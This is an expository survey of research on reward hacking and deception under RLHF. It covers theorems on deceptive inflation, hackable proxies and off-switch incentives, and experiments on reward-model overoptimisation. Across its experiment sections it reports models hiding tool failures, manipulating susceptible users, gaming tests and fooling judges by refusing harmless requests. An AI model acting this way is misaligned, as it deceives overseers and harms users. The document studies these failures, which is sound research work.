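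But suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and that the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 90% chance of hiding a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but it leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at −4.4. Installing openly is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail over stopping, because the evaluator can see that an open attempt hides no failure.

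When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, RLHF never leads to the right choice, however suspicious the evaluator is. It leads to hidden failures if the evaluator is trusting and pointless attempts if the evaluator is suspicious. Stopping always produces a silent log, whereas suppressing errors produces a silent log only if the installation fails and a visible success otherwise, so suppression always looks better to the evaluator than stopping.

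### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two kinds of failure in their model. They write J for a policy's average true value and J_obs for its average value in the evaluator's eyes. E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates what the policy achieves, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻ is the average underestimate, counted in the same way. It follows that

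J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to another if it looks better and has a higher E⁺. It shows "overjustification" if its true value is lower but is underestimated less, as measured by a lower E⁻. A policy can meet either definition without intent.

The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that the evaluator compares expected values as the Bradley–Terry model describes. It also assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and treats them as if the evaluator had seen everything. Under these assumptions, RLHF selects a policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not also have the highest J_obs, the selected policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the truly best one.

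The proof uses the fact that the selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its J_obs − J is larger. By the equation, it must have a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻ than the best policy. In the table, suppressing errors has an E⁺ of 1.5, while installing openly has none. In the suspicious case, stopping has an E⁻ of 5.4, which the pointless attempt avoids.

The evaluator cannot always fix this by answering strategically. Lang and colleagues give a case in which no pattern of answers gives the agent a reason to prefer the best option. The agent can choose a, b or c. Outcome c is the best, but an agent that tries for c occasionally ends up at a. Outcomes b and c look identical to the evaluator, so the feedback has to give them the same score. If that score is higher than a's, the agent chooses b, which earns it every time. If it is lower, the agent chooses a.

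The gap closes if the evaluator knows exactly which policy is acting and reasons perfectly about it, because overestimates and underestimates then cancel on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also leave out systems that tell people what happened, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and reports false gains. *RLHS* (2025), which gives evaluators simulated hindsight, adds that Lang and colleagues' model ends with the interaction, so it does not count the harm when someone later acts on a false belief. An overestimate alone doesn't prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the best available policy also looks better than it is.

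### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

If the developer knew the evaluator's beliefs, a learning algorithm could take them into account. Lang and colleagues show that this removes some errors but may leave the evaluator's values ambiguous. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the developer can learn from the feedback only that their average value is 11. The true value of each is 11, but the feedback is equally consistent with a value of 1 for the installation without suppression and 21 for the one with it. A developer who inferred those values would train the agent to suppress errors.

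In general, the evaluator would make exactly the same choices if the developer added to the true values any pattern that the reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation. When no such pattern exists, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated cases. It led to the best policy in three, although they attributed one of those to luck.

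People do not hold beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and Forré model only their beliefs about the weighted features that make up their judgements. Suppose someone cares a lot about security holes but never suspects one in any program they compare. That feature then adds nothing to their judgements, so their choices would be the same whether its weight were −1 or −1,000. More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the weight.

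An exact model of someone's beliefs is hardly realistic, so Lang and Forré ask only that the developer's model "cover" the true one. Roughly, a single linear translation must turn the model's description of what happened into the features actually present, and its description of what the person believes into the features the person thinks are present. Ordinary RLHF uses the same description for both, so it recovers how good an outcome looks to the person. Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from large pretrained networks. Someone would still have to establish that these networks represent people's mistakes as well as the facts, which ordinary feedback cannot easily confirm.

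### Paying a monitor to object

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add another AI system to the model. They first restate the earlier result as an inequality: a worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true value. In the even-odds case, suppressing errors loses 0.5 in true value and gains 1.5 from evaluation error.

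In their game, a monitor reads the complete record of what the agent did and either describes a deception or reports none. A verifier gives the monitor c points for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there is none, and −c for anything else. The agent loses λ times that score. Li and colleagues study equilibria in which the monitor does as well as it can on every possible record and the agent responds as well as it can to that monitor.

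With a perfect verifier, every such equilibrium is provably honest if an honest best policy exists and the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds its extra gain from evaluation error. The CUDA agent hides a failure in half its attempts, so a penalty of more than 3 points per hidden failure meets the condition for that policy. A correct report outscores an incorrect one by at least c, so an imperfect verifier cannot reverse their order if its average score is always off by less than c/2. The result also holds with such a verifier if the penalties still outweigh the gains.

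This improves on punishing whatever people happen to notice, but it requires much more. The limit on errors applies to every possible record and claim, so the guarantee fails if the verifier is badly wrong about even one type of deception. The monitor must also have access to everything relevant, so the theorem is useful for a log that is complete but too long for a person to read, but not for damage that never enters the log.

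### Proxies that cannot mislead

Perhaps developers could accept an incomplete measure as long as it never prefers a worse policy to a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when this is possible. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

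In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because whenever it ranks one set of clean rooms above another, that set is worth at least as much under the true reward.

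That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The proxy values them at 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the available policies include every small change to some policy's action probabilities, a true reward and a proxy can be unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the action's reward times how often the policy is expected to take it, with later actions counting for less if the designer discounts the future. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these frequencies.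 If two reward functions define different directions, some small change to the policy raises its value under one and lowers it under the other.

For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists unless the frequencies for those policies all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this exception to the original theorem. But training can usually adjust a neural network's action probabilities in tiny steps, so developers can seldom rely on the finite case.

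The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is trivial and training never produces anything close to either policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The paper proves that its repaired rewards pass this test, but passing may not mean much if the reference policy is poor. If the reference policy stopped after installing the drivers, suppressing errors would not count as hacking, because it has a true value of 3 and the reference policy has a true value of 1.

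Even with a correct reward, the problem remains if the system predicts the world badly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large sets of policies, two models of how the world works must rank all policies identically, reverse the order of some pair, or include one model that ranks all policies as equal. Restricting the system to a finite list of policies guarantees a safe alternative for rewards but not for world models. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead a system can plan before such reversals may become large.

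### Leaving out something people value

A reversed pair could be harmless in practice. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which pursuing an incomplete goal is certain to cause harm. In the paper's model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The system's goal includes only some of these attributes, and limited resources force the system to give up some attributes to get more of others.

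They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four quantities can sum to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the service shifts resources towards them, the total value rises to 20, when every quantity is 5, and then falls. If quantities cannot go below zero, the service ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

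Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimisation settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Gains elsewhere might make up for this, but their main theorem rules that out when the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set for every value u. In practice, this means that no attribute can grow or shrink for ever while people remain at least that well off. Under this condition, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually brings people to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that without the condition some incomplete proxies do not have this effect.

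The theorem assumes the proxy stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that if people can change the proxy at regular intervals in response to how the system has allocated resources, the system can produce value even under adversarial assumptions about its behaviour. In the example, the designers could start rewarding diversity and well-being once the total peaked at 20.

This result is compatible with the argument that patching does not converge because the two rest on different assumptions. Here, the designers can see what has become scarce, and the system accepts each new goal. If a decline in well-being took years to show up, the designers would update the proxy too late. An evaluator who cannot see an attribute might never update the proxy.

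### Learning a goal and influencing it

Updating also gives a system that plans ahead a possible reason to influence the next update. Armstrong and colleagues, whose child could choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, put riggable and uninfluenceable learning into symbols. Let ρ(R | h) be the probability that the learner assigns to goal R after a history h. Learning is unriggable if the average final value of ρ(R | h) is the same whatever the learner does. It is uninfluenceable if

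ρ(R | h) = Σ P(μ | h) η(R | μ)

Here μ is a possible world, the sum runs over all possible worlds, and η is a fixed rule that determines how likely each goal is to be right in each world. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because looking for evidence cannot shift the learner's beliefs on average. The converse holds only if the learner considers a large enough set of worlds.

Rigging can produce a worse result by every relevant standard. Suppose each career still earns points only on its own goal, 10 for banking and 1 for medicine, but asking the mother, who will say "banker", now takes 2 points off both goals. If the child asks her and becomes a banker, the result is worth 8 by the banking goal and −2 by the medical one. If the child asks the father, which loses no points, and becomes a banker anyway, the result is worth 10 and 0, which is 2 better by either goal. But the father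 would say "doctor", so the child would score that plan by the medical goal and get 0. The child therefore asks the mother, giving up 2 points so that the result is scored by the banking goal.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, analyses such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A system that maximises reward has a reason to tamper with feedback only if one arrow runs from its action to the feedback and another from the feedback to that reward. Developers can remove the first arrow by securing the feedback channel. They can also make the system judge plans by its current reward function, so that altering the feedback later does not raise a plan's score. As with approval-directed agents, this removes the reason to tamper but does not correct any mistakes in the current reward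 function.

The safeguard is harder to define if the person's values really change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll and colleagues, adds a variable θ to the usual model of decision-making to represent what the person wants at each moment. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. Suppose a news app can either give a reader careful articles, which are worth 6 by the reader's present standards, or cultivate a taste for outrage and then satisfy it, which is worth 1 by the present standards and 9 by the later ones. Maximising satisfaction by the later standards favours outrage. Always using the present standards avoids this, but it would also stop the app from helping a reader acquire a taste for something better.

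Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose standards count. Each either leaves the system an incentive to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious.

### Why a system might ask first

Approval can also control a system while it is running. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a system would want a person to be able to stop it. A robot has a plan whose value to the person, U, it does not know. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide. The robot's goal is the person's own benefit. If the person knows U and decides rationally, the plan goes ahead only when U is positive, so asking is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero:

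E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Asking is therefore never worse than the robot's other options, and it is better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose the robot believes there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Asking is worth 6 on average, because the person blocks the plan if it is bad.

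Human error reduces this benefit. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, asking is worth 6 − 10q, so asking is better than acting only if q is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10q, so an error rate of just 5% removes the advantage of asking. A more confident robot therefore has less reason to defer to an unreliable overseer, even if its confidence is misplaced. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

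Someone who approves every request gives the robot no useful information. In the example, asking would then be worth 2, the same as acting, and any delay would make asking the worse choice. If people who routinely accept permission prompts began to accept them automatically, a system that followed the game's reasoning would have no reason to ask.

The incentive also disappears if the robot can see the plan's value and the person cannot. The robot can carry out good plans and switch itself off when a plan is bad, which is worth 6 on average without any help. If it asks about a good plan, a person who knows only that most such plans are bad may refuse. A robot that really serves the person's interests loses nothing by acting alone, but if its designers gave it a slightly wrong idea of those interests, nobody gets the chance to stop it. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is the person's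 benefit. A robot that wanted approval for its own sake might ask often and describe its plans misleadingly.

### Ideal optimisers and trained networks

Most of these theorems concern systems that have found the best policy for their goal, but training finds a policy that scored well, which may not be close to the best.

| Result | Which policies it covers |
|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues on partial views | Main theorem: policies with the highest apparent value. A supporting lemma: any policy that looks better than another and is worse |
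| Li and colleagues on monitors | An agent and a monitor that each make their best response |
| Skalse and colleagues on hackable proxies | Any pair of policies in the set, optimal or not |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on omitted attributes | Any path that pushes the proxy to its limit |
| Armstrong and colleagues on rigging | The definitions cover any policy. The prediction that a system will rig its goal assumes that it maximises expected reward |
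| *The Off-Switch Game* | Robots that choose the action with the highest expected value |

For a network trained on approval, the lemma by Lang and colleagues is probably more useful than their theorem. A network that never suppressed errors during training may never do so, even though suppression would score best. But the lemma applies whenever a trained network looks better than some alternative and is actually worse, however poorly the network was optimised, though it does not predict how often that will happen. Skalse and colleagues avoid assuming that training finds the best policy, because reinforcement learning often stops short of it and can suddenly find a better one. But they prove only that a harmful step exists, not that training will take it.

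There is some evidence that further training can bring a network closer to the theorists' ideal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run, giving each version opposite beliefs about its grader in two conditions. In one condition, the grader rewarded completing the task while the organisation's leaders demanded honesty. In the other, these roles were reversed. The early version behaved much the same in both conditions. The late version broke an explicit promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but far more often when it believed the grader rewarded task completion. There was a similar gap in how often it falsified logs. This is one model on two tasks, but a developer who relies on a network being a poor optimiser should expect that protection to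 weaken as training continues.

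## Experiments with simulated evaluators

To test whether training produces these exploits, researchers have to run it. This is expensive with human evaluators, who must judge the policy's work at many points during training. Many researchers have therefore used a model or a program in place of human evaluators. In these simulations, unlike in the development of real systems, researchers often have a measure of true value that they can check at any time and keep hidden from the policy.

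### Rising, then falling

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for many of these experiments. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) stood in for the human evaluator. It compared pairs of answers written by a language model and always preferred the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised answers against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is trained to write answers that the smaller reward model scores higher.

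With both methods, the small model's score kept climbing while the large model's score rose and then fell. The team measured how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how much the optimised policy's answers differ from the original policy's. If R is the change in the large model's score, the curves fit these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

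reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance, and β reflects how quickly that gain shrinks. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n sampling improves the true score most, by 1.25, at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers improves it by only 1.16, although the small model rates the chosen answers more highly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

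The true score fell, so this was not the benign form of Goodhart's law, in which it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model learns to favour length and still favours it when answers become far too long.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A penalty for moving away from the original policy did not improve the true score at a given distance from it, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings. A policy with five times as many parameters exploited the reward model no more than the smaller policy did. This is mildly reassuring, but the team compared only two sizes and thought neither policy could deliberately manipulate the reward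 model.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh feedback would help. If developers trained a new reward model k times at equal intervals during optimization, the final true score would rise by βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same. Going from 50 rounds to 100 would then add only as much as going from one round to two. The team did not test this estimate.

### More data and better judges

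Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true value. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists RLHF, these direct methods and selection among finished answers as prone to the problem.

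More comparisons help, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of a human evaluator and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true score that each reward model could deliver grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That quantity is only about 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

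Aouad and colleagues model optimisation as picking the best of a set of random draws from a bell curve. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the expected maximum of that many draws grows very slowly with M. The theory also implies that the distance developers let a policy move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of feedback. They tested the law on selecting and reweighting finished answers, but have not yet tested it on policy training or human preferences.

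A judge that reasons before giving a score might be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate the scores out of nine given by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The team then used the judges to train three language models by reinforcement learning.

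Every policy trained on judges that gave a score immediately eventually hacked its reward severely. Most reached the top score from their own judge while their scores from the larger model fell. Bigger judges only delayed the hacking, and supplying scoring criteria written by the larger model did not prevent it either.

Policies trained on the reasoning judges seemed to do far better, since their scores from the larger model also rose, slowly at first and then very quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read about 100 of one policy's answers, they found that it consistently refused harmless requests and added text that convinced the judge that refusing was correct. The larger model still gave such answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this tactic. On a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy also beat Google's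 Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

A graph of this run would look like a success, because the supposed true value keeps rising to the end. An experiment that treats a simulated evaluator's verdict as the truth cannot detect a policy that fools that evaluator. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not reveal the problem either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the larger model, the reasoning judge used to train the deceptive policy scored 85.9, and the biggest judge without reasoning scored 87.8.

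### High scores for gibberish

Reward models can also make mistakes that no human reader would make. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find meaningless text that reward models score highly, using only the scores as feedback. One of the reward models they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test. The table gives average scores over 100 prompts.

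| Text | Score from the top-ranked reward model | Score from a second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random text | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish found by the first version of the search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish found by the second version of the search | 43.8 | 14.8 |

The top-ranked reward model scored all 800 samples from the second search above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, compared with about 1% of samples before training. The random text, included as a control, scored badly, so the reward models do not give high scores to all unfamiliar text, and the search had to find particular patterns that they score too highly.

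Zhang and colleagues' results show that a reward model can top a public ranking and still make enormous errors, which a policy can find without access to the reward model's internal workings. The results do not imply that a normal chatbot would drift into gibberish, because the researchers deliberately pushed the search outside ordinary language and used no penalty for moving away from the original policy. A person would catch this particular exploit at a glance.

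### Users who can be won over

In the experiments described so far, the policy exploited a model's imperfect imitation of an evaluator. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead simulated users whose own ratings reward bad behaviour. They wanted to know what would happen if companies trained chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

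The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training. Another copy of the model usually played both the user and the rater, but GPT-4o-mini played both roles in one setting where Llama was not realistic enough. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations in four kinds of setting.

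| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The pleasant experience that follows the harmful choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
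| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The chatbot behaved well at the start, apart from some lapses in its advice on risky choices. The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The booking case closely resembles the hidden CUDA failure that Lang and colleagues analysed, because the user cannot see the tool fail.

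Everyone in a therapy-style conversation is unlikely to reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers made only some of the users susceptible. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. After training, it treated two almost identical users differently when only these character traits differed. The result also held when the two groups differed in other ways.

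Harmful encouragement can raise a chatbot's average rating even if only a small minority of users respond well to it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by one point and lowers everyone else's by one. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, but encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 0.02. The gain is tiny, but as long as the chatbot can tell the groups apart, ratings from the other 98% don't penalize this behavior.

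Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the differences disappeared. At that rate, a developer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with susceptible users.

The researchers also asked the chatbot to write private reasoning before it replied, which it had not done in training. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often accepted manipulation for that purpose. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. They do not treat this reasoning as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest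 with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

### Two attempts at a fix

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety data into every round of training. Even when the safety data made up 75% of the total, it did not reduce the harmful behaviour by much. But it improved the chatbots' scores on the public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the fix had worked.

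They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It still avoided admitting the error, and the filter was less likely to flag the new behaviour. This is a fairly clear example of a nearest unblocked strategy. The new behaviour may also be harder for users to detect, since a traveller eventually discovers that a ticket does not exist but may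 never suspect that the doubts about the weather were insincere.

The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations there, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from borderline ones that passed. A filter can therefore judge most conversations correctly and still let through ones that consistently train the chatbot toward harmful behavior. Other researchers have since studied what happens when developers keep patching during training.

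### Tampering, and cheating at small games

Flattery leaves the reward mechanism intact, but *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, tested whether language models rewarded for flattery and similar behaviour would go on to tamper with their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the study used carefully crafted sequences of training tasks and found tampering only in very rare cases. It suggests that rewarding flattery can lead to tampering, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training often does.

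Researchers can study milder forms of tampering in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games. Several of the games track both a reward that the player sees and a hidden score that reflects what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text and had four language models play them without special training. In one game, the player should water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.3 in this game but a hidden score of 3.4.

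In another game, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, and the player sees a penalty only if a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. However, all four models used the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not behaving well only when watched. The instructions did not explain the goal or the rules, so the models may not have known they were doing anything wrong.

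Çağatan and Zhao partly tested that explanation with a boat race, in which a player can collect points by moving back and forth over one square instead of completing laps. Telling one model to complete laps raised its average hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0. A related model that reasoned at length scored 48.4 without being told the goal. Unclear instructions therefore explain only some of the failure. Apparently safe behaviour could also come from a misunderstanding. One model scored well for not resisting shutdown because it mistook the square that shut it down for an object to collect.

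The researchers then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, these models played badly and showed no such gap between the two scores. After training, the largest model earned about 40 visible points and 25 hidden points in the supervisor game. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to go back and forth, which earned about 22 visible points and almost no hidden ones.

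The boat race shows that training does not always find the strategy that scores best. Completing laps would have earned about 50 points on both scores, so the visible reward favoured honest racing, but the models found a quick source of points and never tried the better strategy. Rewarding good work more highly may therefore not be enough if training settles on an exploit before it encounters good work. The researchers tried encouraging the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves, giving more precise credit for each move and rewarding varied output, but none of these solved the problem in the games where they tried them.

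### What a model learns before it cheats

Reward hacking may be easier to prevent if there are early signs of it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for such signs while training models to solve programming problems. An incomplete set of automatic tests with three known loopholes served as the evaluator, and a complete set, hidden from the model, measured true success. In the main run, the model's pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

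At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how the model might exploit the tests. Two other models graded the replies. The model became noticeably better at judging correctness by about step 27, at predicting test results by step 47 and at explaining exploits by step 103. Sustained cheating began only at about step 164. The researchers defined this as cheating in at least a quarter of solutions in two consecutive checks.

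These replies helped predict cheating even when the model's behaviour still looked good. Versions that cheated less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later. The model's written reasoning was a less complete guide because it left out about a third of the exploits the model could explain when asked.

The model's account of its cheating also changed. At step 40, its reasoning presented 82% of a fixed set of cheating solutions as correct. By step 200, it presented 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. The cheating thus looked more like a mistake early on, but later the model recognized that the tests would accept a wrong answer.

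At step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, cheating concentrated on the third. When they rewarded true success instead, cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. After 80 steps of this training, they restored the faulty tests, and sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

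This is good evidence that suppressing an exploit need not erase what the model has learned about it, but weaker evidence that the model wanted to cheat. A careful code reviewer also needs to recognise a wrong program that would pass the tests, and Beigi and colleagues accept that the same abilities can serve honest work. The model also switched to the remaining loophole during further training that rewarded using it, so the switch does not show that the model was already pursuing the reward. The experiment covers one kind of task and loopholes the researchers already knew about, which makes the warning signs easier to find than they might be elsewhere.

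### From simulated people to real ones

Simulated users have whatever weaknesses their designers give them. Williams and colleagues chose prompts that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so their experiment cannot estimate how many real people would do the same. It shows that if such people exist and the chatbot can recognise them, training can teach it to target them. They argue that this is concerning because it can happen even when very few users are susceptible. They also note that running the experiment on real people would be expensive and could be unethical.

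In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that appealed to simulated audiences. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different characters who chose between competing texts. Training usually made the texts more persuasive but also more misleading, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. For example, disinformation in social media posts by a Qwen model rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although it fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in posts by a Llama model.

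El and Zou also asked people which of Llama's sales pitches would make them more likely to buy the product. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it about 55.9% of the time, so their choices predicted the overall human preference well on this task.

The gain does not show that the pitches deceived anyone. Training increased the share of pitches that misrepresented the product only from 2.3% to 2.6%, too small a change to explain most of the gain. Better writing probably explains more of it. To find out whether training can make people accept something false, experimenters need human judges and questions with verifiable answers.

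## Experiments with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers that language models gave before and after reinforcement learning. The team knew the correct answers to the questions. The judging took about 150 hours.

### More approval without more correct answers

In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to consult the passage and decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their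 own tests. The team sampled 250 questions for each task. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, did not know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice.

The team did not design any of the rewards to encourage deception. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate training runs, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

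| Training run | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

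The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its two figures are comparable. After the first run, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

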